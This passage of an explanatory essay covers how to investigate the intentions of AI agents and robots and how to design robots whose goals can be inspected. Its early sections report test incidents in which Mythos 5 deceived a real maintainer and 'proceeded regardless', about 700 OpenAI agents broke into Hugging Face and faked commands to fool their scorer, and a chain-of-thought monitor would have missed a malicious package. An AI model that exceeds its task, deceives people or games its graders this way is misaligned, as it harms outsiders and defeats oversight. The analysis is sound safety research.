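Momentum may also explain an apparent conflict between AISI's results and Anthropic's own October analysis of the GitHub attack. Infobae reports that when Anthropic edited the model's notes to warn it, before the attack began, that it might harm real people, the share of reruns in which it started the attack fell from 83 to 13 per cent. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2 per cent of reruns, or 5 per cent when the researchers inserted evidence that the developers were real. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, adds that three other models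 started the attack in 0 to 13 per cent of reruns under similar conditions. AISI's summary came from a later point, after Mythos 5 had posted its first hostile message to the project. So the facts about the maintainer may have mattered before the model's first hostile step but hardly at all afterwards.

AISI and Anthropic discussed their findings with each other as they worked, so their agreement is not fully independent. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, and AISI is also giving it access to the GitHub records. On 20 October, METR published a related review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It was based only on a report that Anthropic had written, so it is not an independent check on either investigation.

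### Seven hundred agents and a scorer

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined a larger attack. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given each agent an exercise in exploiting a particular software flaw, but some of the exercises were accidentally impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

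Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer, the program that would grade them, worked, rather than to steal the answers. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any of their exercises. But they believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way.

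Ward and colleagues' behavioural test gives some support to this reading. The agents could already get the flags and attacked anyway, so getting the flags was not a sufficient reason for the attack. They still lacked a way to make a flag look legitimate. Activity against Hugging Face also fell sharply after the break-in revealed little useful information about the scorer, as we would expect if the agents attacked in order to understand it. But many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time, for reasons the investigators could not establish, so the fall is weak evidence.

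The agents were trying to defeat a check that OpenAI had never set up, just as the kitchen robot with the faulty depth reading was trying to get past an obstacle that wasn't there.

Unlike Mythos 5, these agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. According to Wijk and colleagues, they joined because they thought it would be useful to the group and because they tended to help their peers. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own exercise so that the others could learn from the result. An investigator who read only one such agent's actions, without the messages, might have concluded that it was trying to fail.

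OpenAI had deactivated the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, so Wijk and colleagues could not query it or rerun those agents with one thing changed. They had to infer the motive largely from messages and chains of thought. They had six days on OpenAI's premises to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and found that it often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. About 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained faked commands, which the agents had inserted while testing ways to deceive the scorer.

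### Knowledge, negligence or neither

Mythos 5 was trying to get the flag, and getting the maintainer to accept the code was a means to that. The model deceived the maintainer on purpose, at least under the description "persuading this persona". Nothing in either investigation suggests that it wanted to hurt anyone, so the harm it risked to a real person was a side effect, though it is less clear whether the model foresaw it.

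AISI's experiment shows that Mythos 5 could work out that it would harm someone, but not that it had worked this out when it acted. The model had the evidence in its notes and drew the right conclusion when asked. If having a belief just means being ready to state it, Mythos 5 knew it would harm someone. If it also expected the harm to be almost certain, then it obliquely intended the harm by Ashton's definition. But the copy that answered AISI's question was not the copy that attacked. The investigators ran the two separately from the same summary, and the question itself drew the attention of the copy that was asked to the harm. Similarly, a driver who hadn't noticed a red light may agree at once that it was red when a passenger mentions it.

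Some of the runs fit negligence better, which means failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. In AISI's reruns, the models explicitly considered harm to real people in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs where they attacked, depending on the model. Other runs look more like recklessness. In one of Anthropic's reruns, Mythos 5 observed that a site looked like either the real one or a very complete simulation, and wrote that it was "proceeding regardless".

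We might accuse a person who behaved like this of wilful blindness, but that charge assumes a single mind that suspects the truth and avoids finding out. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, though readings of its internal activity weakly suggested that it sometimes sounded surer than it was. It is more cautious to say that the evidence of harm affected the model's answers but had little effect on its choice of action. The model did not simply lack information, because giving it more did not stop it. But it is also unclear whether the model knew about the harm in the sense that matters for intention, which requires the agent to have expected the harm when it chose to act.

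By contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 made a mistake about permission in another of Anthropic's incidents. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered the company, which had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. The robot that took "clear the counter" to include the vase made the same kind of mistake, which an owner can correct by telling the robot what she wants.

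Such a correction might not last in a kitchen robot that behaved like Mythos 5. Suppose the robot correctly answers that the vase is fragile and that its owner treasures it, then sweeps it off the counter. Neither a better camera nor a fuller description of the vase would help. An order to leave the vase alone might work if the owner repeated it just before each reach. A manufacturer that tested the robot only by asking what would break the vase would pass it as safe. Reading the robot's chain of thought might not be enough either. Anthropic found that software monitoring Mythos 5's chain of thought would have missed its malicious package, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated.

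### Two kicks and the missing records

According to The Decoder, METR thinks an independent inquiry into an AI agent's misbehaviour should establish which models were involved and under what conditions, which safeguards were active, and how the agent's reasoning developed. It should then look for the cause in the agent's training. Public accounts of the kick in Urumqi do not even make clear what was controlling the robot.

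The museum in Xiangyang did at least explain the kick, blaming it on its operator's mistakes. If that is right, investigators should ask about the operator's intentions, not the robot's. But the explanation comes from the organisation that put on the show, and even the training records that the girl's family has requested would not show what happened in the seconds before the kick. To check the museum's account, an investigator would need a timed record of the operator's commands and the robot's movements, to see whether the leg moved as commanded.

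If a trained network had chosen the kick, an investigator repeating AISI's method would need a copy of the network as it was that day, the camera images and joint readings from just before the kick, and a simulation accurate enough to continue the movement from there. AISI could tell Mythos 5 that its target was real by adding a sentence to its notes, but the investigator would have to alter the camera images to give a robot's network more evidence that a child was in front of it. If the network outputs only joint movements, she could not ask it whether the kick would hurt anyone. She could use a probe to check whether its activity registered the child, and then see whether the leg moved as if nobody were there.

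## Building robots whose goals can be inspected

Anyone who investigates a kick or a broken vase depends on choices the robot's makers made earlier. If the software didn't store its plan or record who was steering, nobody can recover that information afterwards. Designers can have the robot keep its goals in a form that people can read before it moves, show what it is doing through its movements and displays, and record enough for an investigator to reconstruct the event.

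### Goals written down in advance

In a *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) system, the robot's goals are separate entries in its software that an engineer can look up. Beliefs are what the software treats as true of the robot's surroundings, desires are the outcomes the robot is set to bring about, and intentions are the plans it has committed to. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) traces the design to Bratman, the philosopher behind the two bombers example, and to a formal logic by Rao and Georgeff.

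*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) describes such a robot with four ingredients:

$$M=\langle S,\,B,\,G,\,\Pi\rangle$$

Here S is the set of states the system could be in, B is what the robot currently believes, G is what it is trying to achieve, and Π is a set of plan templates. Each template has a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. When an event matches the trigger and the robot's beliefs satisfy the condition, the robot adopts the template as an intention. A step can be an action, such as closing the gripper, or another intention with steps of its own. The intentions therefore form a tree, with the overall task at its root.

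Suppose the kitchen robot's library contains these templates:

- **Clear the counter.** The trigger is the owner's instruction, the condition is that something is on the counter, and the steps are to put away each object.
- **Put away a plate.** The trigger is a plate on the counter, the condition is that there is space in the cupboard, and the steps are to reach, grip, lift and place.
- **Free the route.** The trigger is an object between the hand and the plate, the condition is that the object is not fragile, and the step is to push it aside.

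If "free the route" was active when the vase fell, the engineer can read up the tree to see that the robot pushed the vase to free the route, freed the route to put away the plate, and put away the plate to clear the counter. This series answers Anscombe's question "why?" and shows that pushing the vase was a means. If only "put away a plate" was active, pushing the vase was not part of the plan, and the engineer can check the robot's beliefs instead. The breakage was a foreseen side effect if the robot believed its arm would hit the vase, and unforeseen if its beliefs didn't include a vase.

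The tree also helps her choose a repair. "Free the route" should never have applied to a glass vase, so she checks why its condition passed and perhaps finds that the vision software labelled the vase a plastic jug. But she can trust the word "fragile" in the robot's beliefs only as much as the network that supplies it.

The drawback is that somebody has to write the templates, and no author can foresee every kitchen. Manufacturers use trained networks largely because kitchens vary so much. One compromise is to keep the tree and let a learned policy carry out steps such as "reach for the plate", but then the tree doesn't describe the movements within each step. It contains only "put away a plate", whether the policy sweeps the vase aside because it learned to or the elbow slips. The engineer can reliably tell why the robot reached for the plate, but not why its arm took that path.

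She could recover part of what is lost by attaching an expected result to each step. Picking up a plate should move only the plate, so the software could compare camera images from before and after the reach and stop the robot if anything else has moved. This check would catch a habit of sweeping things aside before it did much damage, perhaps when the robot had moved only a salt cellar, but it would not reveal the policy's goal.

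In a BDI system, ordinary code looks up an intention in the tree and selects the next step from it, which an engineer can check by reading the code. This is an advantage over a plan written by a language model, which may have little influence on the arm, as experiments that altered such text have shown.

Ordinary users can also benefit from seeing a robot's plan. In *SHRIMP* (2026), people used a robot to set a table, prepare a snack and clean the table. They rated the system as significantly more transparent when they could see and edit its list of steps than when they saw no plan, though part of the higher rating may have come from having control. Nineteen participants said that seeing the steps helped them understand the system. Some participants used the list to find out how the robot's plan differed from what they had asked for. An owner who sees "remove vase" on such a list can delete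 that step before anything breaks. But the list includes only planned actions, so it can't help her prevent accidents such as the robot hitting something with its elbow.

### Movement that shows its target

A person standing near a moving robot arm may have only a second to work out where it is going. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties of movement that would help her. A movement is *predictable* if someone who already knows the robot's goal would expect it, and *legible* if someone who doesn't know the goal can infer the goal early in the movement.

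The most predictable path is usually the one with the lowest cost, such as the shortest. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the standard measure of legibility:

$$\text{Legibility}(\xi)=\frac{\int_0^T P(g^*\mid\xi_{0\to t})\,f(t)\,dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\,dt}$$

- ξ is the path of the hand, and T is how long the movement takes.
- g\* is the robot's actual goal.
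- P is the probability that a watcher gives to that goal after seeing the path up to time t. It comes from the kind of inverse planning that Baker and colleagues used.
- f(t) is a weight that is larger early in the movement, so that a clue in the first half-second counts for more than one at the end.

The score is a weighted average of the watcher's confidence in the right answer. It would be 1 if she were certain from the start.

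A reaching example shows how the two properties conflict. Suppose a plate and the vase are both 40 centimetres in front of the robot's hand, with the plate 10 centimetres to the left and the vase 10 centimetres to the right. The watcher at first thinks they are equally likely targets. Suppose also that her odds on the plate multiply by *e* (about 2.7) for every 5 centimetres by which the hand is closer to the plate than to the vase.

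The straight path to the plate is about 41 centimetres long. After 14 centimetres, the watcher gives the plate a probability of 62 per cent, which is not much better than a guess. If the hand instead moves diagonally at first, 10 centimetres left and 10 forward, and then goes straight ahead, she gives the plate 77 per cent after the same 14 centimetres. The whole path is only 3 centimetres longer, but someone who knew that the plate was the robot's goal might wonder why it was taking a detour.

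Dragan and colleagues' experiments supported their prediction that predictability and legibility can conflict. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) then studied what happens when a robot exaggerates its movements too much. They set a limit on how far a movement could depart from what a watcher would expect. More legible paths helped novice users within this limit, but paths beyond it confused them and made them significantly less confident that they knew what the robot was doing.

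The example suggests why. If the hand swings 30 centimetres to the left while moving 10 forward, the same calculation gives the plate a probability of 94 per cent, because it allows for only two goals. A real observer may decide that the hand is going for the sink, or that the robot is broken.

Legible motion has also helped people who work with a robot. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, tested planned motion in a physical task shared by a robot and a person. The results suggested that predictable and legible movement improved performance, made the work more fluent and raised ratings such as trust or comfort. *Legibot* (2024) applied the idea to a simulated restaurant robot and found that people could better predict where it was going, but acknowledged that legibility is hard to balance against efficiency. In a home, the extra time that legible motion takes may matter less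 than the extra space it needs, because an arm that bends outwards to show that it is going for the plate can hit something else with its elbow.

The method also assumes that the software has an explicit goal. A planner that receives "plate" as its target can exaggerate the robot's movement towards the plate, but a vision-language-action model may have no such explicit target. Researchers have therefore begun to build legibility into learned policies. Several use *diffusion models*, networks that start with random numbers and refine them step by step into a movement. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticises an earlier system, Legibility Diffuser, because it ignores how ambiguous the surroundings are and needs a person to tune the strength of the effect. The 2026 method instead trains the policy to move in a legible or a predictable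 style.

This makes a learned robot easier to read when it does what someone asked, but it helps less when the robot pursues a goal that nobody intended. If training has taught the policy to exaggerate its movement towards the object named in the instruction, the arm might first move clearly towards the plate and still end up at the vase. Dragan's thesis also extends the same mathematics to deceptive movement. An investigator should therefore find out how the maker generated the movement before treating an early bend to the left as evidence of the robot's goal.

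Sometimes no movement will make a robot's goal clear. If the plate stands directly behind the vase, a hand reaching straight ahead could be going for either. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that a robot move more predictably as its uncertainty increases, and that it explicitly yield or ask for clarification when its motion cannot resolve the ambiguity. Asking "Shall I move the vase?" would take a few seconds, and the owner's answer would make clear what she wanted.

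Legible motion shows where the hand is going but reveals very little about anything along the way. If the robot reaches legibly for the plate and its elbow hits the vase beside the route, the motion is good evidence that the vase was not the target. The watcher still can't tell from the motion whether the software had predicted the collision.

### Displays that show the robot's decisions

A screen can show goals that a robot's movements don't reveal. Robert Wortham, Andreas Theodorou and Joanna Bryson tested this with a small wheeled robot that selected its actions from an explicit plan. The display showed which parts of the plan were active as the robot moved. In *Improving Robot Transparency* (2017), they reported that untrained observers understood the robot substantially better when they could see the display.

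A similar screen on the kitchen robot might read "Putting away: plate. Objects detected: plate, saucepan." A guest who noticed that the vase was missing from the list could move it to safety. If she didn't notice in time, she could at least tell an investigator what the screen had shown.

People can also learn how a robot makes decisions before they start working with it. In *Improving HRI through robot architecture transparency*, Hindemith (2021) had people work with a control system designed to make a robot's behaviour and decisions easier to follow. Visual programming, in which people arrange blocks on a screen instead of writing code, improved their knowledge of the system. Those who knew more were significantly better at reaching the goal of the interaction.

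Many other studies ask people how transparent a robot seems, which is a weaker test. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) developed a questionnaire for this purpose. Changing how transparent the robot's behaviour was also changed how much people trusted and accepted it. But design changes aimed at one perception, such as predictability, also affected others.

A manufacturer could therefore raise trust with a display that taught people nothing. To test a display, the manufacturer could stop the robot halfway through a reach and ask people what it will do next. Some of them could be shown a false display, with captions from a different evening. If both groups trust the robot equally and predict its movements equally badly, the real display isn't helping people understand what the robot will do.

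Such a display is a particular risk on a robot with a learned policy, because the policy may not contain a readable plan to show. A designer could have a language model write captions based on the instruction and the camera image. The captions would look convincing, but they would be guesses by a system that doesn't control the arm. A better display would show only information that affects the arm's movement. Engineers can test for this by changing the information and seeing whether the arm responds.

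The simplest display, a light that comes on when a person takes the controls, may also be the most useful. *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* (2026) tested a written equivalent. Adding a short factual disclosure to a video significantly helped people tell whether a robot was autonomous or teleoperated, and whether the footage was real or computer-generated. They also judged more accurately what robots can do. The experiment used videos, so it doesn't prove that a crowd at a live show would notice a light. But a sign reading "operator in control" would have made clear whether someone was operating the Urumqi robot, which news reports still disagreed about days later.

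### A flight recorder for the kitchen

In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots should carry an equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which they called an *ethical black box*. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) explains that the box would record all the relevant data, including the internal states of any software that makes the robot's ethical decisions. An investigator could use the sequence of those states to find out why the robot made a wrong decision.

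*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a draft open standard for recording what the robot senses, what its motors do and what its control software decides. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) also includes high-level decisions by the robot's AI. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) recommends recording the behaviour of both the system and its operator, with the time and place. A recorder would need to store somewhat more than this to settle the case of the vase.

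| What the recorder keeps | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Camera images and other sensor readings | Whether the vase was in view |
| Commands to each joint, and the joint's measured position | Whether a worn elbow took the arm off its path |
| Movements the software considered, with their predicted results and scores | Whether the robot foresaw the breakage, and whether it gained anything from it |
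| Every instruction, and who gave it | Whether the guest had told the robot to get rid of the vase |
| Who or what was in control at each moment | Whether a remote operator was steering |
| The exact version of the software and the network | Which network to rerun and examine |

The row on predicted results is the most valuable for working out intention, because it would supply the figures for Ward and colleagues' test, but it is also the row most likely to be blank for a learned policy.

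If the robot has a learned policy, the recorder should save the version of the network, its exact inputs and any random numbers it used. Engineers can then rerun the network to recompute its internal activity and search that activity for signs of the vase, so the recorder doesn't have to store the activity itself.

The joint data should be easy to store. A robot that sends 200 four-byte commands a second to each of its 40 joints produces about 115 megabytes an hour, so a cheap memory card could hold weeks of it. Camera images take up far more space, so designers have to decide how long to keep them. According to *Robot Accident Investigation*, aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data before overwriting it, while a car's recorder may keep as little as 30 seconds.

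A thirty-second recording would cover the collision and the reach that led to it, but not the guest's instruction an hour earlier. A full day's recording would still omit the earlier evenings when the robot left the vase intact, which can change the odds of malice as much as the accident does. A well-designed recorder might therefore keep instructions, control changes and a brief summary of each evening for months, but overwrite the images after a day unless something breaks.

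Winfield and his colleagues have also tested how people would use the data. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one trial, in which they staged a mock accident with volunteers, one of whom wore a powered frame that supports the upper body. Other volunteers acted as investigators. They interviewed the injured person and the witnesses, then compared the testimony with the black box data to establish what happened, why it happened and how to prevent it from happening again.

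The trial was one of a series in a project called RoboTIPS, which aims to develop both the recorder and the investigation process. Staged accidents suit this work because the organisers know what happened. They could give the recorder's data to half of the investigators and withhold it from the rest, then count how often each group reached the right answer. That would measure how much the recorder adds to a good interview. A staged accident involving a stored movement would still be fairly easy to investigate. A harder trial would use two robots that have learned different goals but both break a vase.

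Privacy is the main objection to a recorder in the home. The recorder has to film the kitchen to show whether the vase was in view, and it has to record voices to show who gave an instruction. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* lists privacy among the unanswered questions, along with which data to record, how often and for how long. A designer could keep the recordings on the robot, encrypt them and require the owner's consent to unlock them. But the guest may have been filmed too, and an owner whose instruction caused the accident has a reason to refuse consent.

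Leaving the manufacturer in charge creates the opposite problem, since the manufacturer may be at fault. The family in Xiangyang faced a similar obstacle because the museum held the records. An independent body could hold a second key, so that neither the owner nor the manufacturer could suppress the record alone.

### What standards and laws require

IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard from the engineers' association IEEE, defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 that a tester can check. It has separate levels for different groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. A robot that answers questions about its plans but keeps no record might therefore score well for its owner and badly for an investigator. Buyers and regulators can use the standard to specify what they want, but it doesn't require a robot to reach any particular level.

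The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets binding requirements for machinery. According to the software company Onix, manufacturers must comply with it after 20 January 2027. Four of its requirements bear on a robot's goals or its records:

- The control system must be able to keep a log of interventions and of the versions of safety software that somebody uploads, for five years after each upload.
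- If a machine has "self-evolving behaviour or logic" and some autonomy, it must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems. The data must last for a year.
- The machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely, and collect evidence of any change to its software.
- Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must tell its operators, in a way they can understand, "what it is going to do and why".

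A duty to explain "why" nearly requires a robot to have readable goals. But a comprehensible explanation can still be wrong, and the regulation has no test for whether the stated reason produced the action. Its definitions also omit "self-evolving", so a manufacturer might argue that the term does not cover a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory.

The two logs would be of limited help to the owner of the vase. Both exist "exclusively" to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine meets the requirements. The logging rules give her no right to see the data. The one-year record covers the safety system, such as software that stops the arm when a person comes close, but not the policy that made the arm reach past the vase.

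The regulation may not cover her robot. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if they come under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment, and someone will have to decide whether a two-armed robot is a household appliance. It also excludes "specific equipment for use in fairgrounds or amusement parks", but a general-purpose humanoid that performs in a park may not fit that description. Standards bodies are still working out details for the machines that are covered. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026) describes a 2026 draft European standard, prEN 50742, that deals with tracing logs and collecting evidence.

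The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains a broader duty that requires AI systems it classes as high-risk to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Omnibus, changed how this applies to robots. It moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's first annex, according to a recital quoted by EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks. For most purposes, the Act does not apply directly to products in Section B. The EU intends to write corresponding requirements into the laws for each sector "in due course", so an industrial robot's logging duties under this route depend on future rules.

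Summaries of the change differ. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists machinery among the products that must comply with the high-risk rules by 2 August 2028. That is the general date for AI in regulated products, but the article's list doesn't reflect machinery's move to Section B.

A home robot that escapes the machinery rules might still come under the AI Act as radio equipment, which Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists in Section A. The high-risk rules would then apply directly from August 2028, but only if the AI is a safety component and the product requires an outside assessment. The Omnibus narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude AI used only for purposes such as user assistance, automation or convenience. A network that clears counters seems to fit that exclusion, while a separate network that keeps the arm from hitting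 people would not. European law may therefore eventually require a log of why the robot failed to stop, but not of why it was reaching.

China has started by identifying the machines. Trivium China's *Humanoid robots get ID cards* (2026) reports that on 22 May 2026 a standards committee backed by the industry ministry launched a platform that will give every humanoid robot in the country a 29-character code. The code includes the country, the company and the product model, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing*. Anyone can scan a robot's code in the street to see who made it and when, according to Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026). More than 28,000 robots already had a code when The Next Web published *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID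 code*, which found no equivalent in the United States or Europe.

Biometric Update's *China creates digital ID for humanoid robots* quotes a commentator who expects the scheme to help with accident investigation and liability, but also sees implications for privacy and for the state's reach into private property. The code could have confirmed which model of robot kicked the boy in Urumqi, which an engineer needs to know before she can look for the right software. She would still need a record of the commands to find out whether the person with the remote control had ordered the kick.
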